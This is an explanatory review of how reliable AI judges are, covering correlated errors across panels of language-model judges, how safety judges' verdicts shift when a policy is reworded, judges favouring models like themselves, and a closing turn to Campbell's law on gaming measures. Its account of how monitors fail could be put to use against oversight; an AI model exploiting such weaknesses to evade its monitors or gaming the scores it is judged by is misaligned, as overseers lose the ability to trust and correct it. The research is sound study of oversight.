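Five judges whose errors have a correlation of .25 are worth 5/(1 + 4 × .25) = 2.5 independent judges. As more judges are added, this number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of .25 no panel is worth more than 4 independent judges.

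| Judges on the panel | Worth at ρ = .10 | Worth at ρ = .25 | Worth at ρ = .40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, and it measures how much their average varies, not how often their majority is right. It therefore doesn't show that a panel with weak judges can do worse than its best member.

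*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

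The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need labels to identify that judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

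Some of this shared error may arise because the models and the people define "contradiction" differently. When all nine judges were wrong, in about half of their mistakes they saw a contradiction where people saw none. If the models apply a looser standard than the people did, every judge will look wrong on the same pairs. Kohli also estimated that a panel of people would be worth four to six independent votes. That estimate favors people because it draws labels at random from the pooled answers, which removes any tendency for particular people to err together.

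### How alike different models' mistakes are

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. To measure shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

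On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company raised this kind of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

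Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' answers are. Their formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared and unrelated mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, a total of 65.3%. If they give the same answer on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favor different options don't count as completely different.

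Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Errors in the answer keys might explain part of this. If three answers in a key of 100 are wrong, they account for half the apparent mistakes a model makes when it misses six questions, but few of them when it misses 40. Two good models will often "miss" those three in the same way. Key errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since many of the models missed a large share of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the more capable models of the time, got only 51% right on one of the tests.

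Mistakes that a judge shares with a model also distort the score it gives that model. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and the more capable Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it can't give credit for a correct answer that it judges to be wrong.

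### Fewer mistakes or different mistakes

A developer can reduce shared errors by choosing judges that make fewer mistakes or judges that make different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If one judge accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts *p*₂, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

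The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent judges would have, and the rest is due to the correlation between their errors. With two equally accurate judges, halving the error rate can do more good than halving the correlation:

| False claims each judge accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | .30 | 8.8% |
| 20% | .15 | 6.4% |
| 10% | .30 | 3.7% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), ranging from very small to very large. They read each model's verdict on a claim both from its own yes-or-no answer and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Two models might give the same answer for different internal reasons, so their activations might reveal different mistakes.

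Using probes on the models' activations instead of their written answers cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The share expected if their errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the written answers' (.28 and .25). The probes also had the advantage of training on labeled examples, while the models answered without any.

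Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With the same type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from .36 to .26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Whether two judges come from the same family is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they will have in common.

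Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the written answers, after the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't catch errors where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because each model's answers are consistent.

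### The same criteria with two kinds of judge

Rao and Callison-Burch came closest to testing whether a differently designed judge makes different mistakes. On nine datasets, they gave the same criteria to three language models that reason before each verdict and to Jev and the Decider, which return only probabilities.

Seven of the datasets use graded scales. The table covers Jev and the three language models. Its figures are a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The last column compares each person with the average of the others.

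| What they rated | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by people learning English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a conversation | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about set topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
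| Replies in chats between invented characters | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed more with one another than with the labels every time. Noisy labels alone could produce this pattern, and on four of the six datasets with several human raters, the judges matched the labels at least as well as one rater matched the others.

Stronger evidence comes from the specific wrong answers that the judges shared. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of the seven datasets, 84 in all, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%. That baseline is how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label. It is high because it allows for general habits such as strictness.

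The result hardly changed when the models reasoned for longer, read the whole rubric at once, or were replaced with more expensive versions. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

Shared errors also limit what a developer can gain by passing uncertain cases from one judge to another. In such a system, a cheap judge keeps the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a more expensive one. The system can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge keeps and correctly decides some cases that the expensive judge would get wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, the best version of the system for each graded dataset had at most 14 such cases.

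With the original three language models as the second judge, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 percentage points, with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, the standard version with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts didn't significantly beat the best single judge either. Passing cases on did save money, often more than half the cost of using the best language model.

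### Other explanations for the repeated errors

Rao and Callison-Burch offer several explanations for the repeated errors but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts on cases that people also dispute. In the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed, but the other ten can't be explained this way.

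The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' criteria left out. The raters placed 36.3% of their judgments on learners' essays in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most 4.2% there. The judges' version of the scale described the top level of grammar as native-like, and a judge that took this literally would seldom give it to a learner. Literal reading, a general tendency to avoid top marks and similar training could each have contributed to the gap.

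These explanations have different remedies. If the criteria omitted a convention, adding it should correct every judge. If the models learned the same habits in training, rewriting the criteria may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges sample essays for each level, or giving the same criteria to untrained people. If those people made the same mistakes as the models, the criteria would be the more likely cause.

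The Decider's results give some support to training as the explanation. It read the same criteria as the other judges but placed 10.7% of the essay judgments in the top two levels, and in one setup it matched the labels almost as well as the human raters matched one another. The language models repeated its confident errors on these essays no more often than the baseline predicted. The Decider was trained on many labeled examples, which may have taught it how people use such scales. Rao and Callison-Burch still consider this result unexplained, and it comes from only one dataset.

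### Does a common script cause shared errors?

A researcher could test how much a common script contributes to correlated errors by using several judges and several scripts that are about equally accurate. The judges would all use the same script in one condition and each use a different script in the other. If their errors were less correlated with different scripts, the common script would be partly responsible for the correlation.

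No one appears to have published this experiment. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which adapts the umpiring of military wargames to AI grading, points out that earlier work on panels varied the judges but not the method they used to reach a verdict.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) came closest in *SynthAVE*. They had seven models check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the color is silver". Each model used three prompts, one giving direct instructions, one including examples and one assigning a role with detailed guidelines. The resulting 21 judges each checked 12,726 products. The table gives the average accuracy of the majority verdict for different panels.

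| Panel | Verdicts per product | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

For the same number of verdicts, changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Errors correlated at .53 when one model used two different prompts, and at .34 between different models. This suggests that a model's errors depend more on what it has learned than on how its instructions are worded. The full panel of 21 was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

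Prompts had some effect, since adding two more to a panel of three or seven models raised accuracy by about 2 points. However, the .34 figure includes both pairs of models that shared a prompt and pairs that didn't. Comparing those two groups would come close to the missing experiment, and the team plans to release the verdicts needed for that comparison.

The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel agreed with the label each product was created with. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 3%. Relying on the panel's agreement in this way may help explain why the panel beat its best member by 3 points, while Kohli's panels mostly did worse than their best members.

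Kohli changed the prompt for all nine judges at once. Rewording it or reversing the order of the possible answers left the average error correlation between .39 and .40. Asking every judge to reason step by step raised the correlation to .46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. The panel was then equivalent to 1.9 independent judges instead of 2.2. Skeptics of prescribed reasoning would expect this result, though the effect is small and the instruction didn't specify the steps. Because the judges always shared a prompt, the experiment can't show how much less correlated their errors would have been if each judge had a different one.

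A shared prompt can cause shared error. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had individual models answer the same multiple-choice questions many times. When each answer was sampled separately, a model's mistakes on different questions showed no detectable tendency to occur together. When Ali put the same five worked examples before every question in a round, mistakes in that round began to cluster. One small model copied the letters of the examples' answers. The test compared each model's mistakes across different questions, so it doesn't measure how much shared error a prompt causes across a panel. In a more direct case, the contradiction judge's instructions led three different models to count agents' reports of a teammate's mistakes as falsehoods.

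Two experiments are more favorable to varied prompts. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had two copies of ChatGPT discuss which of two answers was better. The pair matched people's preferences on 60% of questions when given different role descriptions, and on 53.8%, no better than a single copy, when given identical ones. But the test had only 80 questions, so the difference amounts to five of them, and the judges talked to each other before deciding. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) found that having one model answer several interpretations of a yes-or-no question often worked better than asking several models, but those models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

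Song and colleagues' AI judges agreed more when they used the same rubric headings, but without human ratings no one can tell whether they also made more of the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides only weak evidence that common training gives models shared faults. It compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, using known outcomes rather than human labels to measure their errors. The errors had correlations of .74 to .82, which the paper attributes to overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. But forecasting errors are correlated even when forecasters have done nothing wrong. Two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors, because their forecasts are equally far from each outcome.

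The evidence suggests that most of the errors that models share come from training, and that a common reasoning procedure adds more when the procedure is wrong or incomplete. This is an inference from experiments designed to answer other questions.

A common script can also reduce shared errors while making the remaining ones more correlated. In RubricBench, Qwen3.5-Plus was wrong on 43.1% of its choices without a rubric and 15.8% with human criteria. Without a rubric, two judges with its accuracy and independent mistakes would both be wrong 0.431² = 18.6% of the time. With human criteria, they would both be wrong 15.8% of the time even if they made exactly the same mistakes. RubricBench's pairs exaggerate the benefit of good criteria, but the example shows that high correlation alone isn't enough reason to reject a script.

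### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many organizations rely on the same algorithm. One danger is that a single fault will affect all of them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can lower the average quality of decisions even if nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than each organization's own method.

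As a simplified example from hiring, suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, while human screeners wrongly reject 20%. If two firms both use the program, both reject the same 10% of good applicants. If each firm has its own human screeners and their mistakes are independent, both firms reject only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Each firm makes more mistakes with human screeners, but fewer good applicants are rejected by both.

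Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real résumés and 20 firms. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with the 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% expected if firms had chosen interviewees at random. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Twenty perfect screeners would all choose the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%.

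Later work is less pessimistic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can combine several different ones. In its simulations, firms that shared such a combination made the best hires, closely followed by firms that each used a different algorithm. Firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worst.

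### Should judges on a panel follow different procedures?

The hiring example also applies to AI overseers when any one of them can block an action. Suppose the best available procedure misses 10% of dangerous actions, and two judges using it miss the same ones. If the judges instead used two weaker procedures that each miss 20%, only 4% would get past both, provided their errors were independent. That share rises to 8.8% at an error correlation of .30 and 10% at .375, using Gorbett and colleagues' formula. Scarinci and colleagues measured a correlation of .34 between different models, and Kohli measured .39, so most or all of the advantage could disappear. The two judges would also block more harmless actions. If each wrongly blocked 5% of them independently, together they would block nearly 10%.

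The case for different procedures is weaker still when the panel decides by majority vote. A panel of three judges that are each right 80% of the time reaches 89.6% accuracy only if their errors are independent. A single procedure that is right 90% of the time does slightly better, even if every judge using it makes the same mistakes. Giving judges different procedures therefore makes sense mainly when the procedures are about equally accurate, or when missing a problem is much worse than raising a false alarm.

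The simulations in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also suggest introducing variety when people write the procedure that the judges follow. Several people could each write a list of criteria without seeing the others' lists, and an editor could merge them into one list for all the judges. Zhang and colleagues created RubricBench's human criteria in much this way, but they didn't test whether the merged lists worked better than one annotator's list. Merging can add a criterion that one writer missed only if another writer included it.

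## How procedures fail on cases they were not written for

Suppose a formula predicts from a man's age and habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Meehl, who came up with this example, never denied that such cases exist, but he doubted that experts could tell real exceptions from hunches.

Even someone who is good at spotting rare exceptions will find it hard to improve on a formula by overruling it. Imagine that a formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and is wrong about 20 of them, who have hidden reasons to stay at home. An expert spots 15 of the 20, but also mistakenly sees a reason to stay at home in 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. The expert overrules the formula 64 times and is right 15 times, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 54, made up of the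 5 missed exceptions and the 49 mistaken overrulings.

When experts overrule a formula's yes-or-no predictions, they reduce errors only if they are right in more than half of those cases. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, a broken leg is a good reason to overrule it, because anyone can check the leg and it nearly settles the question. An interviewer's feeling that a candidate has potential can't be checked that way, and it leaves much more doubt about how the candidate will perform.

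### When people overrule a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant while passing over one with a better rating.

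Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, those workers should have stayed longer. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

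The study wasn't an experiment, and its data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The result is also an average, so some of the exceptions may have been good decisions. But it agrees with the research on offenders, where risk levels that assessors had changed predicted reoffending less well than the formula's original levels.

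In both studies, people overruled a formula in their ordinary work, often based on an impression. Neither study isolates the case Meehl conceded, in which someone learns a decisive fact that the formula cannot use. An organization could keep most of the formula's benefit and still allow for such facts by accepting an exception only when someone writes down the fact behind it and another person can check it.

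### When the whole population is new

A formula can also fail on a large share of cases if people use it in a setting unlike the one it was developed in. A well-known recent example is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned American hospitals about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The usual measure is again the area under the curve, which is 0.50 for guessing. Epic, the software company that sold the model, reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers found 0.63 in a 2021 test on 27,697 people.

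*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an average of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests whose results ranged widely, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had said.

Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, though it still raised many false alarms and its performance varied between institutions. These figures show that a hospital couldn't rely on accuracy measured at three others. They don't compare either version with doctors, so they don't show that free judgment would have done better.

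Developers who reuse a rubric or a judge on new material take the same risk, because the ranking of AI judges can change from one benchmark to the next.

### Rewording the rubric

An AI judge reads its procedure as text, so the wording can affect the verdict even when the meaning stays the same, whereas a formula gives the same answer however someone describes it.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this effect in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers had a language model rewrite the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with equally strong ones, or moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked a sample of 500 rewrites, including some meant to change the policy's emphasis.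 A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it kept the same scope, exceptions and burden of proof, among other things.

Judges sometimes give different verdicts even when nothing has changed, so Weng and colleagues ran the same policy three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed. They also tested a policy that really was more lenient. All figures are percentages of verdicts.

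| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changed under a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' results, judges reacted more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that they reacted about equally to both. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The most disruptive rewrite that kept the meaning, a change of sentence structure, changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. That is still a serious problem for an AI overseer, because someone who edited a safety policy only to make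 it easier to read could unintentionally change one verdict in ten.

In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. Under the original policy, the judge rated this refusal unsafe and did so again on all three reruns, which only made the wrong verdict look reliable. When the policy was reworded to put its exceptions first, the judge rated the same behavior safe. None of the exceptions was relevant to the request, so the rewording seems to have produced the right verdict by accident.

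The first four judges in the table are small, inexpensive models. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large one, was no more likely to change its verdict after an equivalent rewrite than when the case was not rewritten. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts came on clear cases after rewrites that kept the meaning. But about half the cases in that analysis were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so about 30% of changes would fall in that group by chance. The model's instability looks like ordinary noise, which averaging several verdicts would reduce.

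### Are stronger judges less sensitive?

One large model is weak evidence, and another study had a less clear-cut result. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a human judgment of whether the AI's work met it. Some cases are research reports of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The others are logs of programming agents, which average about 49,000 tokens. Two groups labeled every case separately and then resolved their disagreements.

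The best judge on the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7, and the best on the logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Guessing would score 50. The human groups averaged 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the logs, measured against final labels they had helped to set.

Peng and colleagues then gave six judges a stricter instruction, to accept a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely. On the programming logs, the two weakest judges gained 8.5 and 11.8 points, and the researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. But the strongest judge, Kimi K2.6, lost 9.2 points, a change of similar size. The instruction also changed the standard for accepting a criterion, so a judge that follows instructions well should respond to it.

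Stronger judges therefore seem less sensitive to changes in wording alone, though only one has passed a careful test. They still respond to instructions about how strict to be, and a developer needs labeled cases to tell whether those instructions help.

### Checking several criteria at once

Developers often save money by asking a judge to check several criteria in one request. In Peng and colleagues' test, this made little difference on the research reports, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. But on the programming logs, all six judges lost accuracy once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five criteria. It had scored 80.8 on the full set of logs, so a loss that large would leave it at about the level of guessing.

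The exact losses are uncertain because the researchers ran this test on only a fifth of the benchmark. If that fifth had the same mix of labels as the whole, it would contain only about 29 unmet criteria from the programming logs. The score gives met and unmet criteria equal weight as groups, so a few mistakes on the unmet ones can move it by several points. But losses of this size across six judges are unlikely to be due to chance.

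Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that reading the whole rubric at once seldom hurt the judges they tested, which graded essays, answers and conversations. The length of the material probably explains much of the difference. To check whether an agent followed a rule about its tools, a judge may have to look at dozens of actions scattered through a long log, then repeat the search for each criterion. A developer whose procedure works on short answers may therefore need to split it into separate requests to evaluate agents, which costs more because the judge has to reread the log for each request.

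### When the criteria leave out what decides the case

An AI judge can read every criterion correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the list omits the point that decides the case. Nagl reports the results of *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which AI models wrote three judgments for a Polish exam for people who want to serve on the appeals board for public contracts. The official committee failed all three for fundamental legal errors, with scores of 8 to 37 out of 100. An AI judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90.

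A points scheme gives credit for each thing a candidate gets right, so a judgment can score well despite an error that no court would tolerate. The committee knew that such an error should fail the whole answer. Nagl suggests that examiners write down in advance which errors are fatal, but notes that nobody has tested whether this would have corrected the judge. There were only three judgments, and the judge had the correct analysis in front of it, so it may also have had a fault that no extra rule would fix.

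Criteria can also leave out a good answer that their author didn't think of. Suppose a law exam gives 4 points for question A and 6 points for question B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate argues well that the answer to A is no. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible solution as wrong, but this candidate can't get more than 4 of the 10 points. Removing question B from the total doesn't solve the problem, because a good answer to A alone would then earn full marks for less than half the work. Someone has to decide how many points an answer that stops at A should earn, because the original scheme doesn't specify this.

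As of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions of this kind. There is indirect evidence that they cause problems. In one set of German cases, the AI judge had a model solution, and its main disagreements with human graders included results reached by a different line of reasoning. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners disagreed on a point that the rules did not cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored at or near the majority's reading and none adopted the minority's, which was also defensible. Agreement among judges is least informative in such a case, because they may share a default for questions that the procedure leaves open.

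### When the judge follows the letter

A criterion can also cover the right point and still produce the wrong verdict when the judge follows its wording and ignores its purpose. One research report in Peng and colleagues' benchmark described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report never explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard. The human label was "met" because the report covered the substance.

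Peng and colleagues also tested a remedy: telling judges to look for the meaning and accept different wording. On the programming logs, this instruction made five of the six judges less accurate, by 2.5 to 8.1 points.

Another of their examples suggests why. A rule required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the rule as followed because the agent already knew what the file contained. This reading is sensible if the rule exists to stop agents from overwriting things they haven't seen. But the human annotators labeled the rule "not met" because they had instructions to apply requirements about tools strictly.

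In other cases judges replaced the criterion with their own idea of good behavior. One criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A general instruction to be literal or flexible can't correct both kinds of mistake. Whoever writes each criterion would have to say what it is for and how strictly to apply it, which would make rubrics longer and slower to write.

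Taking the majority of repeated verdicts doesn't help when a judge consistently misreads a criterion. If the judge is right on 40% of attempts, the majority of three attempts is right 35% of the time, and the majority of nine only 27%. Most of the judges in the benchmark gained a few points on the programming logs from voting three or five times, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes because voting made its usual mistakes more likely.

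### Freezing the rubric and requiring evidence

One response is to leave less to the judge's discretion, as Hong and colleagues' system, RULERS, does with its frozen checklist and required quotations. The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores for one set of student essays matched human scores, measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

| Method | Agreement with human scores |
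|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.46 |
| The same score, adjusted to fit 200 human-scored essays | 0.54 |
| RULERS | 0.71 |
| RULERS without the frozen checklist | 0.68 |
| RULERS without required evidence | 0.68 |
| RULERS without the final match to the spread of human scores | 0.66 |

About a third of the improvement over a single overall score came from adjusting to human scores, which needs no checklist. Removing any one part of RULERS lowered agreement only slightly on these essays, within the margin of error. But each removal also lowered agreement on the other three datasets, so the parts probably contribute. On one of those datasets, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS when the judge was a Llama model. All the judges in these tests were 2024 models.

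Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it, and the scores from RULERS stayed relatively stable. The system used 3.4 times as many tokens per essay as asking for an overall score, and it needs human-scored examples for every new task. It did almost as well on the essays with 100 examples as with 200.

Freezing a rubric applies the same wording to every case, but it doesn't show that the wording is right. If moving the exceptions changes 9% of a judge's verdicts, a developer who freezes one version still doesn't know whether the other was more accurate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their system keeps any gaps in the original rubric. If the rubric's author didn't foresee a kind of case, the system will make the same mistake on it every time.

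Requiring a judge to quote evidence lets a program check for invented quotations, but it doesn't establish that a quotation means what the judge takes it to mean. As Nagl points out, a law student may state a rule only to reject it, and when an answer omits something, there is no passage to quote.

### Abstaining and referring cases to people

Another response is to let the judge decline to give a verdict. Developers can set the threshold for declining so that the remaining verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate, and Nagl cites a physics exam on which this raised agreement. However, the judge then grades fewer items. On a calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human grading.

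The guarantee also holds only for cases like those the developers used to set the threshold, and unforeseen cases are by definition different. A judge may be confident in failing an answer that takes an unexpected path, because every criterion seems to apply and the answer seems to meet none of them. Nagl therefore recommends referring some cases regardless of the judge's confidence, including answers that take an unforeseen path, answers that contradict themselves, and scores close to the pass mark.

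In a made-up example, a judge grades 1,000 answers, 20 of which take a path that the rubric doesn't cover. The judge misgrades all 20, along with 49 of the other 980. Human graders make mistakes on 10% of the answers they receive.

| What goes to people | Judge's errors, ordinary answers | Judge's errors, unforeseen answers | People's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 20 | 0 | 69 |
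| The 100 answers the judge is least sure of | 19 | 18 | 10 | 47 |
| Those 100, plus 50 that fit no expected path | 19 | 3 | 15 | 37 |

Referring uncertain answers to people removes many ordinary errors but few of the unforeseen ones. Adding a check for unexpected paths removes most of those, but it requires 50 more human verdicts and makes the grading less consistent. Two identical answers that go to different people may get different scores, whereas a judge with a frozen rubric would have given both the same wrong score.

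Adding a human reviewer does not always help. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers stopped far fewer of the dangerous ones than the classifier did. Graders also tend to move toward a grade they have already seen, so Nagl advises examiners to form their own view before looking at the judge's. No one has yet tested whether examiners who do this on legal exams would catch a confident mistake. Reviewing the cases where the examiner and the judge disagree most looks more promising. On American law exams, such a review found errors by both the professor and the model.

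A developer can also reserve a small part of the score for the grader's own judgment. In a version Nagl describes, graders can award up to a tenth of the points for a sound solution that the rubric doesn't cover, if they explain why in writing. Two graders who agree on everything else can then differ by at most a tenth of the total. But the law student who lost 6 points out of 10 for a defensible answer would get back only one of them.

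If the same gap keeps appearing, it is better to repair the rubric. Nagl proposes issuing a new version, recording the change, and regrading every answer graded under the old one. This would be laborious for a law faculty with hundreds of handwritten exams, but an AI judge can regrade them all by running again, as long as someone has noticed the gap.

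## What happens when AI systems are trained against the procedure

In 1969, schools in Texarkana hired a company to teach pupils who had fallen behind. The company's pay depended on how much the pupils' test scores improved, and its lessons included answers to questions on the final test. The company argued that the contract's goal was to raise scores on that test. The psychologist Donald Campbell discussed the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), where he stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to measure.

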